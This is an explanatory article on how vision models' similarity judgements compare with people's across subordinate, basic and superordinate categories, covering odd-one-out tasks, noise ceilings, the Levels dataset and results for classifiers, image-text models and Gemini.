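# What vision models lack of human conceptual knowledge, and whether training on human judgements makes them more robust

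## How can a vision model's concepts be compared with a person's?

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into numbers, which other software can use to name the object in the picture, find similar pictures or write a caption. Developers often train one large model, called a vision foundation model, on broad data and reuse it for many tasks. The best of these models recognise objects very well, but they may not organise them as people do. People sort things at several levels at once. At the narrowest level, which psychologists call subordinate, a poodle is different from a golden retriever. At the everyday level, called basic, both are dogs. At the broad level, called superordinate, dogs and owls are both animals, while trucks are not.

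In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue that vision models capture the broad relations between objects much less systematically than the narrow ones. They also report that retraining on human-like judgements of similarity reduces the gap and makes the models more accurate on unfamiliar images. They call this "alignment", which in this line of work means agreement with human judgements of similarity, not with human values.

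Comparing a vision model's concepts with a person's requires a measure that works for both. One way is to compare which things each treats as more alike, since this doesn't require a person to read out the numbers in their head or a network to have opinions.

### From images to similarities

A vision model computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each image, called the image's representation or embedding. A ViT-B, a common mid-sized model, produces 768 numbers per image, and the larger SigLIP-So400m produces 1,152. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes these vectors as points in a space with very many dimensions, where two sheep are close together and a sheep and a cake are far apart. A single number need not represent anything a person could name, such as furriness. The information is largely in the points' positions relative to one another.

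The simplest measure of similarity between two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), that gives 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. Doubling the first vector to (2, 4) raises the dot product to 8, although the vector still points in the same direction. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives 0.8 in both cases. Its values run from −1 to 1. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, chose cosine similarity because it nearly always agreed with people at least as well as the dot product did. The 2025 paper uses dot products for the same kind of test.

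A network computes many intermediate vectors before its output, so the experimenter also has to choose which one to use. Experimenters usually choose one from a late stage, either the second-to-last layer or, for models that handle both pictures and text, the output of the part that processes the image. In the 2022 experiments, vectors from earlier layers matched human judgements less closely.

Two models' vectors can't be compared number by number, because the fifth number in one model's vector corresponds to nothing in particular in the other's, and the vectors may not even be the same length. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each of 162 models by a table of similarities between every pair of images in a fixed set. This table has the same size for every model and stays the same if the axes of the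 model's space are rotated. A table of similarities can also come from people, so they can be compared with models in the same way.

### Four kinds of training

Four kinds of pretraining recur in the experiments. In the 2025 comparisons, "ViT" followed by a size (S, B or L) means a model that learned to predict the labels of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. ViT is short for Vision Transformer, which is strictly the name of a network design. CLIP and SigLIP learned from millions of images paired with text. Their training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from those of other texts, and the two differ mainly in the formula that scores the match. CapPa learned by captioning images. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learned from images alone, by training one network to match the output of another.

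All of these models share the Vision Transformer design, so differences between them do not come from the architecture, but they may come from the training data. The ViT classifiers and the first DINO were trained on ImageNet, SigLIP on a web collection named WebLI, CapPa on a private Google dataset, and DINOv2 on a larger image collection of its own. If SigLIP matches people's judgements more closely than a ViT classifier does, the reason could be the text in its training data or the wider range of pictures.

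### Asking people what is alike

The most direct way to collect human similarity judgements is to ask for ratings. Participants see two objects and rate their similarity on a scale, and the experimenter averages the ratings. In the data that Muttenthaler and colleagues use, the scale runs from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). However, two people may give different ratings to the same degree of similarity, and the method only works if people can put a number on similarity. It is also laborious, since a set of only 120 images has 7,140 pairs.

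Arranging images on a screen is quicker. Participants drag pictures around until the distances between them reflect how similar the objects are, and a single arrangement yields a distance for every pair. Two such datasets appear throughout this research, each with 20 participants. One has 118 natural images, and the other has 144 images drawn from 48 categories. Because a screen is flat, however, someone who wants to place a lemon close to both the other fruit and a yellow taxi may find no spot that does both.

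In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three images, a triplet, and picks the one least like the other two. The choice implies that the remaining two are more similar to each other than either is to the odd one, and participants don't have to interpret a rating scale. Whether two images stay together depends on the third. A dog and a cat belong together when the third image is a car, but perhaps not when it is a wolf. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025) therefore defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together as the third image varies.

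Instructions also affect people's judgements. Participants in the arrangement studies had to form semantically meaningful clusters, which steers them towards grouping objects by what they are rather than how they look. An odd-one-out task can leave the basis for comparison open, so some of the disagreement between people may come from interpreting the question differently.

The main source of odd-one-out choices is THINGS, a collection built on 1,854 object concepts that can be named in American English and shown in a photograph. The concepts are at the basic level, such as dog, car, spaghetti and foot (*Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, 2026). In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected the judgements through Amazon Mechanical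 Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, using one photograph per concept. Workers saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one. The researchers told them to focus on the object but gave no rule for what makes an object odd. Half of the choices took less than about three seconds.

Hebart and colleagues collected 5.5 million choices from 14,025 workers. They then removed workers who had clicked too fast or too repetitively, or who had given more than three different ages, which left 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 people. These choices cover under half of one percent of the 1.06 billion triplets that 1,854 objects allow, but each pair of objects appears in about eight of the judged triplets on average. The researchers used the choices to fit a model that describes each object with 66 numbers. Many of the numbers are easy to interpret (one tracks whether a thing is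 a plant, another whether it is a dessert). The model correctly predicts about 64% of the choices held back from the fitting.

Because THINGS comparisons use only one photograph per concept, many are between things as different as a dog and a spoon, but few are between two dogs. This is one reason Muttenthaler and colleagues later collected Levels, a smaller set of odd-one-out choices sorted by how broad the distinction is.

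### One triplet, worked through

The same test works on a model without any new training. Suppose the model's vectors for photographs of a dog, a cat and a car have dot products of 2.0 for dog and cat, 0.5 for dog and car, and 0.3 for cat and car. Dog and cat are the closest pair, so the car is the model's odd one out. If the human participant also chose the car, the triplet counts as a match. The model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of matches over all triplets, and random guessing would give an accuracy of one third.

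To measure how clear-cut the choice was, researchers turn the similarities into probabilities with the softmax function. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each similarity and divides each result by the sum of all three, here 7.39 + 1.65 + 1.35 = 10.39.

| Pair that stays together | Similarity | e to that power | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.71 | car |
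| dog and car | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 | cat |
| cat and car | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.13 | dog |

The spread of the three probabilities measures the model's uncertainty. The standard formula for this is entropy, which multiplies each probability by its natural logarithm, changes the sign of each product and adds the results. For this triplet, the terms are 0.24, 0.29 and 0.27, which add up to about 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The entropy would be 1.10, its maximum, if all three pairs were equally likely, and zero if one pair had all the probability.

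Accuracy does not take these probabilities or their entropy into account. If the similarities had been 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the probabilities would have been about 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, almost an even split, and the entropy would have been 1.09. The car would still have been the odd one out, and the triplet would have counted the same towards accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also compare a model's entropy with the time people take to answer, assuming that people are slower when they are less sure.

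The probabilities have a weakness too, because they depend on the scale of the similarities. Doubling all three numbers in the table doesn't change the choice, but it raises the car's probability from 0.71 to 0.92. Researchers can correct for scale by dividing the similarities by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

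### Comparing whole tables

Ratings and arrangements produce a similarity for every pair of images, so an experimenter can compare all the human similarities with the model's at once, using representational similarity analysis (RSA). The experimenter builds one table of pairwise similarities from the human data and another from the model's vectors for the same images. Because each table is symmetrical, the experimenter writes out only half of it as a single column of numbers, then correlates the two columns.

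The correlation is usually Spearman's, which replaces the numbers with their ranks. For example, four images, of a dog, a cat, a car and a truck, make six pairs. Suppose people rank the pairs from most to least similar as car–truck, dog–cat, dog–truck, dog–car, cat–car, cat–truck. A model gives the same order except that it moves dog–car up to second place, perhaps because both photographs show a street. This moves dog–car by two ranks and two other pairs by one rank each, so Spearman's formula gives a correlation of about 0.83. Identical orders would give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and a complete reversal −1.

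Nobody knows how a human rating of 7 out of 10 should translate into a dot product, so it makes sense to compare ranks, which only requires the order to agree. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation allows for different units but still assumes a straight-line relationship between the two scales. Correlation and odd-one-out accuracy are not interchangeable, however. A poor model's correlation can be close to zero, so a modest gain can multiply it many times over, whereas guessing already gives an odd-one-out accuracy of one third, which can at most triple.

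### How well people agree with one another

No model can match every human choice, because people disagree with one another. Lampinen and Greff give three example triplets. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models alike pick the cake as the odd one out. People are divided over lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, while most vision models choose the cat, apparently based on background and texture. The last triplet is informative about models, but the second is of little use because it has no right answer.

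The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest agreement with human answers that a model could reach, given that people disagree with one another. For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues had 25 or 40 people answer each triplet in several sets of 1,000, then averaged the share of people who gave the most common answer to each triplet. The results lie between about 68% and 69%. The papers on vision models use slightly lower figures, 67.22% in 2022 and 66.67% in 2025. Since chance is 33% and the ceiling is near 67%, a model that scores 50% is about halfway between them.

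Hebart and colleagues note that their method slightly overestimates the ceiling because it always counts whichever answer got the most votes. The bias is small with 25 or 40 respondents but would be large with only a few. If five people guessed at random among three images, the most popular answer would get 56% of their votes on average, although the true level of agreement is one third.

Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. When workers saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, they repeated their choice about 86% of the time. Some may have remembered their first answer, so 86% is an upper limit on their consistency. Still, the gap between 86% and 68% suggests that much of the apparent noise comes from stable differences between individuals. The ceiling near 68% applies to a single answer meant to fit everybody, so a model of one particular person could exceed it.

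For Levels, where five people saw each triplet, Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated the ceiling differently. They held out one participant, checked whether that person agreed with the majority answer of the other four, and repeated this for each of the five. The held-out person has no vote in the majority, which avoids the bias towards the winning answer. But they scored the models differently, against the majority answer of the participants, so a model can exceed the ceiling.

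Suppose three of the five people choose the car, one the dog and one the cat. When any of the three who chose the car is held out, the car is still the most common choice among the rest, so that person agrees with it. The other two people disagree, so agreement is three out of five, or 60%. A model that picks the car scores 100%. If every triplet in the dataset split this way, the ceiling would be 60%, and a model that always picked the most common answer would score 40 points above it. Such a model would predict the group better than a typical member does, as an average of many opinions often will, without having any insight that people lack. The comparison is stricter on THINGS because, outside the repeated sets, the model has to match a single person's choice, and there the ceiling does act as a limit.

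### Testing whether a representation is useful

A representation's usefulness for practical tasks has to be tested separately from its agreement with people. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's representations without changing the model, so its accuracy depends on what the representations already contain. (The 2022 paper instead uses "linear probing" to mean a transformation fitted to human odd-one-out choices.) A few-shot test gives the classifier only a handful of labelled examples of each class, and a one-shot test gives it one. A distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train a classifier and those used to test it, as when it learns "dog" from some breeds and then has to recognise others.

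## Which human knowledge do vision models lack?

Vision models now fall short of people more clearly in how they relate objects to one another than in how accurately they name them. In one experiment in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), recent Vision Transformers and CoCa, a model trained on pictures with text, matched or exceeded human accuracy at naming objects. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, models capture the similarity between closely related things well, but not between things that share only a broad category. People count a dog and a fish as animals even though they look little alike, but a model may represent the two as no more similar to each other than either is to a piece of furniture.

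### Three levels of category

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues introduced the subordinate, basic and superordinate levels in *Basic objects in natural categories* (1976). A picture shows more about some levels than others.

Members of a basic category tend to have similar outlines. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reviews the evidence for this, including an experiment in which three- and four-month-old infants told cats from dogs by their silhouettes alone. Members of a superordinate category rarely share an outline. For example, a snake and an owl are both animals, but their silhouettes look very different.

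Animacy, the division between animate and inanimate things, is one of the main ways the human brain organises objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite brain studies that found this broad division alongside finer distinctions at several scales.

People may not need language or culture to learn to distinguish animate from inanimate things. In *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on experiments with monkeys, Wang (2026) reports that the animals could apply many sorting rules to new pictures, including animate versus inanimate. They failed on categories defined by human culture, and so behaved more like networks trained on images alone than like people. A model could therefore lack a broad category because the visible evidence for it has little influence on the distances the model computes between pictures, or because the category depends on facts that a picture doesn't show.

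### How Levels separates broad from narrow distinctions

Muttenthaler and colleagues built Levels to test these distinctions separately. They took the photographs from ImageNet, whose classes follow WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. ImageNet has so many dog breeds and bird species that participants would have seen far too many of them if the classes had been drawn purely at random. They therefore merged the classes into 717 broader groups, or superclasses, with all the dog breeds in one, and gave each group the same chance of selection.

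A coarse-grained triplet has images from three different categories, such as a dog, a trumpet and a mushroom. A class-boundary triplet has two images from one category and one from another, such as two dogs and a trumpet. A fine-grained triplet has three images from the same category.

When a superclass contained several classes, the researchers sampled one class and took every image in a fine-grained triplet from it. A triplet of dogs would therefore show three poodles rather than a poodle, a beagle and a husky. The participant would have to choose by something like pose, colour or setting, so the triplet wouldn't test whether they can tell breeds apart.

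The researchers recruited 508 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and kept the data from 473. Most of the others had failed too many check questions or repeatedly run out of time. Each participant judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet, for a total of roughly 30,000 triplets. The researchers told participants that they could base their choices on the images' meaning or appearance.

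People found the class-boundary triplets easiest, with a median response time of 2.04 seconds, compared with 3.07 seconds for fine-grained triplets and 3.25 seconds for coarse-grained ones. They also agreed with one another much more often on class-boundary triplets. The noise ceiling is 89.21% for class-boundary triplets, 65.92% for fine-grained ones and 61.92% for coarse-grained ones. The low agreement on coarse-grained triplets suggests that many of them have no clear answer.

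### How the unmodified models score

The table shows how often each model picked the same image as the majority of participants, before any retraining on human-like judgements. The figures come from the supplementary results of the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues.

| Model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.08% | 51.30% | 92.23% |
| ViT-B | 36.10% | 46.04% | 88.73% |
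| ViT-L | 35.45% | 40.75% | 93.67% |
| CapPa ViT-B | 42.99% | 49.36% | 70.37% |
| DINO ViT-B | 52.44% | 62.92% | 90.09% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.38% | 57.72% | 89.74% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.88% | 53.44% | 81.96% |
| SigLIP-So400m | 50.24% | 57.27% | 90.42% |
| Human noise ceiling | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |
| Guessing | 33.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

The contrast is sharpest for ViT-L. It agrees with people on 93.67% of class-boundary triplets, so it almost always keeps two photographs of the same kind of thing together. When the three things are all of different kinds, its agreement falls to 35.45%, about two points above guessing. (The main text of the published article gives the lowest coarse-grained and fine-grained scores as 36.09% and 46.04%. Those are the scores of ViT-B, and ViT-L is lower on both.)

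DINOv2 has the best coarse-grained score, 57.38%, which is 4.5 points below the noise ceiling. This gap understates the shortfall, because a model can exceed the ceiling on Levels, as the retrained models do.

Most models also fall well short of people on fine-grained triplets, which compare three pictures of the same kind of thing. This complicates the claim that models capture relations between close relatives. Because the two kinds of triplet have different ceilings, scores are compared here by how much of the distance from guessing to the ceiling each model covers. ViT-B covers about 10% of that distance on coarse-grained triplets and 39% on fine-grained ones, while SigLIP ViT-B covers 47% and 62%. Seven of the eight models do worse on coarse-grained triplets by this measure. The exception is DINOv2, which covers 84% of the distance on coarse-grained triplets and 75% on fine-grained ones.

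The class-boundary scores are the best evidence that models handle narrow distinctions well, but they come from an easy test. The odd image belongs to a different superclass, so the model has to tell poodles from trumpets rather than from beagles. The ViT classifiers also had an advantage because they were trained to distinguish the same ImageNet classes that Levels uses. That advantage can't fully explain the scores, since the two DINO models and SigLIP-So400m score about 90% without training on those labels.

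Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared seven unmodified models with an older set of human ratings, which provides a check that does not depend on Levels. Joshua Peterson and colleagues had asked people to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from a varied set of objects, and of pairs within five single categories (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture and vegetables). Five of the models agreed better with people within the single categories than across the varied set. For ViT-B, the rank correlations were 0.234 within categories and 0.092 across the varied set. DINOv2 and SigLIP ViT-B agreed slightly better across the varied set. The four models with the largest advantage within categories were the three ViT classifiers and the first DINO, all trained on ImageNet alone. The categories here are much broader than those in Levels, so a pair might be two quite different animals.

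The models' uncertainty, measured by entropy, doesn't match people's response times very well either. Depending on the model, the correlation between the two is −0.014 to 0.184 for coarse-grained triplets and 0.047 to 0.160 for fine-grained ones. It is higher for class-boundary triplets, at 0.208 to 0.432.

### Why a lizard can end up near a plant

The ViT-B classifier represents lizards with vectors close to those for some plants and fruits. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute this to similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Green scales against leaves may help a classifier recognise a particular kind of lizard, but pictures of plants have similar colours and textures.

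Training doesn't correct this partly because, in the standard set-up, the penalty for each image depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a photograph shows an iguana and the model gives "iguana" a probability of 0.7, the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, whether the remaining 0.3 goes to another lizard or to a cabbage. Training rewards the model for separating iguanas from everything else, but it doesn't directly reward placing them nearer to dogs than to cabbages. Some broad structure can still emerge as a by-product, because related animals often look alike.

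This matters when someone reuses the representation to train a new classifier. Suppose the classifier has to learn the category "animal" from a single photograph of a lizard. If the vectors nearest the lizard's include those of fruits and leaves, the classifier will probably accept some plants as animals and reject some dogs.

Other models may make different mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, before retraining, models with different training objectives arranged images differently, and supervised classifiers differed most from the rest. The models therefore share no single arrangement that could be compared with the human one.

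### Which concepts are missing

Levels shows how broad a distinction has to be before a model's judgements differ from people's, but not on which topics they differ most. Muttenthaler and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by sorting the THINGS triplets by concept.

They used a statistical method called VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings). Like the 66-number model of Hebart and colleagues, it describes each object by a list of numbers, or dimensions, fitted to people's choices. It predicts those choices about as well as that model does, so its dimensions are a reasonable summary of what people based their choices on.

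The researchers then grouped the triplets by the concept that distinguished the odd one out from the other two objects. For example, if people paired a sandwich with an apple and rejected a hammer, the concept would be food. The models represented concepts related to food and animals well but did much worse on sports-related and royal objects, especially if they had trained on ImageNet.

A model can do well on animal triplets and still misplace lizards, because it can get many of these triplets right without a general category of animals. Two furry, four-legged animals are easy to group together when the third object is a spoon. A lizard and a bird, or a dog and a fish, are harder to group because they look much less alike.

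Sports equipment and royal objects are harder to group by appearance. A tennis racket, a ball and a pair of skis differ in shape and material, but people use them all for sport. A crown and a throne belong together because of a social institution, monarchy. A photograph can give evidence of such links, for example by showing the objects in the same scene, but it doesn't show the links directly. The result resembles the monkeys' failure on culturally defined categories, but the analysis doesn't show that missing cultural knowledge is the cause. The models trained on ImageNet may have seen too few of these objects.

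### Appearance and meaning

Two systems can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* looked for these reasons by treating a network as a participant in the THINGS experiment.

They mainly studied VGG-16, an older network trained to classify ImageNet images. They computed its vectors for 24,102 photographs, 13 of each THINGS object, and used the vectors to generate 20 million odd-one-out choices. They then applied VICE separately to the network's choices and to the human ones. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people that could be compared directly.

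Two experts from the laboratory rated every dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture of both, or unclear. Being round or green is a visual property, for example, while being food is a semantic one. The raters didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from a network. They agreed on about 82% of the ratings, and a third rater settled the rest.

Most of the human dimensions were semantic, and only a few were mixed. Visual and mixed dimensions made up a much larger share of the network's dimensions. This visual bias also appeared in four other networks, and in a separate analysis that replaced the raters' opinions with a language model's representations of text. CLIP, which was trained on both images and text, had a smaller visual bias than VGG-16.

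Even human and network dimensions that seemed to match could differ in content. One human dimension gave high values to animals. The network's closest equivalent also gave high values to many animals, but it gave very low values to some others and high values to cages, mesh and various natural objects. The link with cages may arise because cages and animals often appear in the same photographs. Someone who saw only the network dimension's highest-scoring images could have labelled it "animals" and missed the difference.

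To measure which dimensions mattered for individual choices, the researchers also removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the probability of choosing the odd one out changed. The dimensions that most affected human choices were mostly semantic, while those that most affected VGG-16's choices were mostly visual or mixed. In a sizeable fraction of the triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, which counts as full agreement under odd-one-out accuracy.

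The two sets of dimensions are not fully comparable, because the human participants were told to focus on the object, while the network's vectors reflect the whole picture, including the background. Some of the network's visual dimensions may result from this difference in the task, and the researchers call for further work on the role of instructions. They also leave open whether people rely on similarly visual features when they first recognise an object. People's semantic bias may instead arise during the slower process of comparing objects.

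### Recognising things by their overall shape

Vision models also differ from people in perception, which is a separate gap from the one in conceptual knowledge. A person who knows that dogs and fish are both animals can still fail to recognise a dog from a poor silhouette, while a network could be excellent at recognising silhouettes but represent dogs and fish as very dissimilar.

Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found evidence that networks neglect overall shape. They gave the network VGG-19 silhouettes of 40 objects, each covered with the surface texture of a different object. Its first answer matched the shape for only five of them, and the correct label for the shape ranked 209th on average. Shape mattered more than texture for artefacts and other rigid objects, but less for animals.

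In a larger study, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks that differed in design and training. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a German radio report, describes three of the alterations. Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others were patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but destroyed its usual outline.

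None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the overall silhouette alone. Models trained on both images and text generally had an advantage, but they lost it when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it alone, according to the news agency report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

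In a follow-up experiment, Kato and colleagues filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most of the networks could not. These networks produced labels such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" and "window screen", which fit the grid formed by the crosses but not the outlined shape.

The perceptual and conceptual gaps probably affect each other. A network that relies on texture is more likely to treat a scaly lizard and a rough-skinned fruit as similar. Better use of outlines could help with basic categories such as cat and dog, because members of each category tend to have similar shapes. It would help less with superordinate categories, because no outline is common to all animals or all tools.

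Networks may also contain more information about shape than their answers suggest. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), researchers retrained only the final decision layer of a Vision Transformer, using shapes seen from typical viewpoints. The network then classified 95% of three-dimensional shapes and 84% of two-dimensional ones correctly, compared with 92% and 87% for people. Because the rest of the network was unchanged, its representations must already have contained much of the necessary information. This task was narrower than naming everyday objects from altered photographs, so the findings don't contradict the *iScience* results, but they suggest that part of the problem is which features determine the network's answer.

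Results for simple geometric figures are even more favourable. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026), networks with various designs, sizes and kinds of training agreed well with people. Agreement was highest in the final layer of convolutional networks, an older design used by VGG-16 and VGG-19, and in the middle layers of Vision Transformers trained on images and text. Tests of conceptual similarity usually use vectors from a late layer, so a low score doesn't show that the network's other layers also lack human-like information.

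## Does more scale, other data or language supply what is missing?

Increasing the size of vision models has not been enough to make them organise concepts as people do. Broader data and language have helped, but unevenly. If human-like organisation came with general ability, the changes that have improved these models for years would close the gap without any special effort.

### Larger networks and different designs

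In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested more than 75 existing networks on the THINGS odd-one-out task. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to a very large Vision Transformer trained on about three billion images. The researchers compared each network's agreement with people to its accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures, a standard measure of progress in computer vision. The correlation was only 0.099, so a network's accuracy barely predicted how well it matched human judgements.

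To test whether the triplet format was responsible, the researchers built a version of the task that used category labels instead of human choices. Each triplet had two images from one broad group in CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, and a third from another group. Accuracy on this version correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.70. Better classifiers were therefore better at finding the odd one out when labels decided the answer, but not when human choices did.

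Because the networks differed in many ways at once, the researchers also compared subsets that differed in only one way. One subset had 16 networks with different architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) but the same training objective, the score that training is designed to improve. NASNet-L's accuracy on ImageNet pictures was about seven points higher than Inception-V1's (80.77% against 73.63%), but the share of THINGS triplets on which it matched people's choices was only about one point higher (51.68% against 50.43%).

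All 16 of these networks were convolutional, so the comparison is weaker evidence about Vision Transformers. Several Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet matched people's choices on only 37% to 42% of the triplets, well below the convolutional networks. But their training also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone.

The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, also did not predict agreement with people. In the 2025 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, larger ImageNet classifiers agreed with people less. On the coarse-grained triplets in Levels, agreement fell from 40.08% for the small ViT-S to 36.10% for ViT-B and 35.45% for the large ViT-L. On fine-grained triplets, it fell by more than ten points. On THINGS, ViT-S scored 39.28%, while the two larger models scored just under 35%.

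These are only three models, all trained on the same 1.3 million or so images. The result shows that enlarging a classifier without adding training data can make its similarities less human-like, but not that size is harmful in general. Results were mixed for SigLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of images and text. Its larger version, So400m, scored between three and nine points higher than its ViT-B version on all three kinds of triplet in Levels, but did slightly worse on the two datasets in which people arranged pictures on a screen. On the set of 118 images, for example, its correlation with the human similarities was 0.226, compared with 0.277 for the smaller version.

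### What a network learns from, and what it learns to do

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the training objective made a clearer difference. They compared copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on the same ImageNet images with different objectives. A copy trained with label smoothing matched people on 45.78% of THINGS triplets, compared with 52.82% for a copy trained with cosine softmax, which scores each label by the direction of the image's vector, regardless of its length. Their ImageNet accuracies were nearly identical, at 77.63% and 77.86%.

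Label smoothing trains the network to give every wrong label the same small probability. For a photograph of an iguana, the target probability for another lizard is the same as for a cabbage. This may discourage the network from representing related things similarly, whereas in ordinary training the loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong labels.

The training objective also mattered for ResNet-50 networks that learned from images without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn to represent two altered copies of one picture similarly and different pictures differently, agreed with people on 47.28% and 47.85% of triplets. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which do not directly compare different pictures in this way, scored about 42%, although they classified ImageNet images more accurately.

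No kind of objective scores highest in every comparison, however. Ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers scored about 51% on THINGS in 2022, higher than any of these label-free networks. In the 2025 results for Vision Transformers, the label-free model did better. The first DINO scored 46.75% on THINGS and the ViT-B classifier scored 34.92%, though both have the same architecture and learned from ImageNet. The details of training seem to matter more than whether it uses labels.

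Broader training data helped too. The 2022 comparison included three Vision Transformers in two versions each, one trained on the usual ImageNet and one on ImageNet-21K, which has many more images and categories. The versions trained on ImageNet-21K agreed with people on about six or seven more triplets in every hundred. We can't tell from these pairs whether the extra images or the extra categories were responsible.

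The benefit of training on images paired with text is clearest on triplets where people were nearly certain of the answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that image-and-text models, and the Vision Transformer trained on three billion images, made almost no errors on these triplets, while most ImageNet networks gave a different answer from people 10% to 30% of the time. The low total scores of the image-and-text models and the Vision Transformer came from the many ambiguous triplets, where even a person often disagrees with the recorded answer. One of the larger CLIP models, for example, scored 46.71% on THINGS overall, below the 50.47% of the much older AlexNet.

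Models trained on broad data also had an advantage after the researchers fitted a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the numbers in each vector, to human choices. The models with the broadest training then reached about 60% to 61.5%, while most of the ImageNet networks reached between 50% and 57%. The image-and-text datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but their size made little difference. The researchers concluded that more data of the same sort was unlikely to take models to the ceiling of about 67%, and that training might need an additional form of supervision.

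### Training on a more natural set of pictures

ImageNet may be the wrong collection, since its many dog breeds poorly reflect what people encounter and talk about. Ecoset is about the same size, but its designers chose its 565 categories to reflect human experience better. They hoped that networks trained on it would perceive more as people do.

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on Ecoset agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did, both on THINGS and on the two arrangement datasets. In 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared Ecoset and ImageNet versions of four older architectures on Levels.

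| Triplets (Ecoset / ImageNet) | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 42.83% / 38.41% | 42.65% / 40.18% | 44.98% / 46.46% | 45.86% / 36.08% |
| Fine-grained | 44.39% / 44.31% | 45.16% / 49.95% | 44.80% / 49.98% | 49.59% / 35.76% |
| Class-boundary | 55.47% / 49.81% | 60.34% / 64.58% | 63.85% / 91.90% | 70.38% / 82.28% |

The Ecoset models are ahead in six of the twelve comparisons in the table, including three of the four for coarse-grained triplets, where their average lead is almost four points. This doesn't support the paper's description of them as worse in most settings. They are clearly weaker on class-boundary triplets, where ImageNet networks have an advantage because Levels uses ImageNet's classes.

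Muttenthaler and colleagues think ImageNet's larger number of categories explains its better results elsewhere. No model trained on Ecoset, which has a more natural choice of categories, comes close to people. The best one scores 45.86% on coarse-grained triplets, where the noise ceiling is 61.92%.

### Models that can answer in words

Language could supply more of what is missing, because text contains facts that photographs rarely show, such as that a lizard is an animal or that a crown belongs to a king. Unlike CLIP and SigLIP, a multimodal language model learns from large amounts of text as well as images and can answer questions about both.

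Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two such models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Levels. They showed each model three images in sequence and asked which was least like the other two. The model had to answer "first", "second" or "third" before explaining its choice.

| Triplets | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best unmodified vision model | Human noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
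| Coarse-grained | 55.0% | 61.3% | 57.38% (DINOv2) | 61.92% |
| Fine-grained | 58.8% | 61.3% | 62.92% (DINO) | 65.92% |
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 89.9% | 93.67% (ViT-L) | 89.21% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beats every unmodified vision model on coarse-grained triplets, the kind on which most of them do worst. But it leads DINOv2, which learned from images alone, by only about four points. Gemini 2.5 Pro also comes within a point of the noise ceiling, although on Levels that ceiling is not an upper limit. The vision models retrained on human-like judgements score between 65.70% and 68.60%, so there was still room for improvement.

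The comparison with vision models is imperfect because the two kinds of model judge similarity differently. A vision model gives each picture a fixed vector, so its similarity for a dog and a cat is the same whatever the third picture shows. A prompted model processes all three pictures together, so it can recognise the objects and use learned information about them to choose a basis for comparison, much as a person might. Its answer may therefore match people's even if its internal vectors would not.

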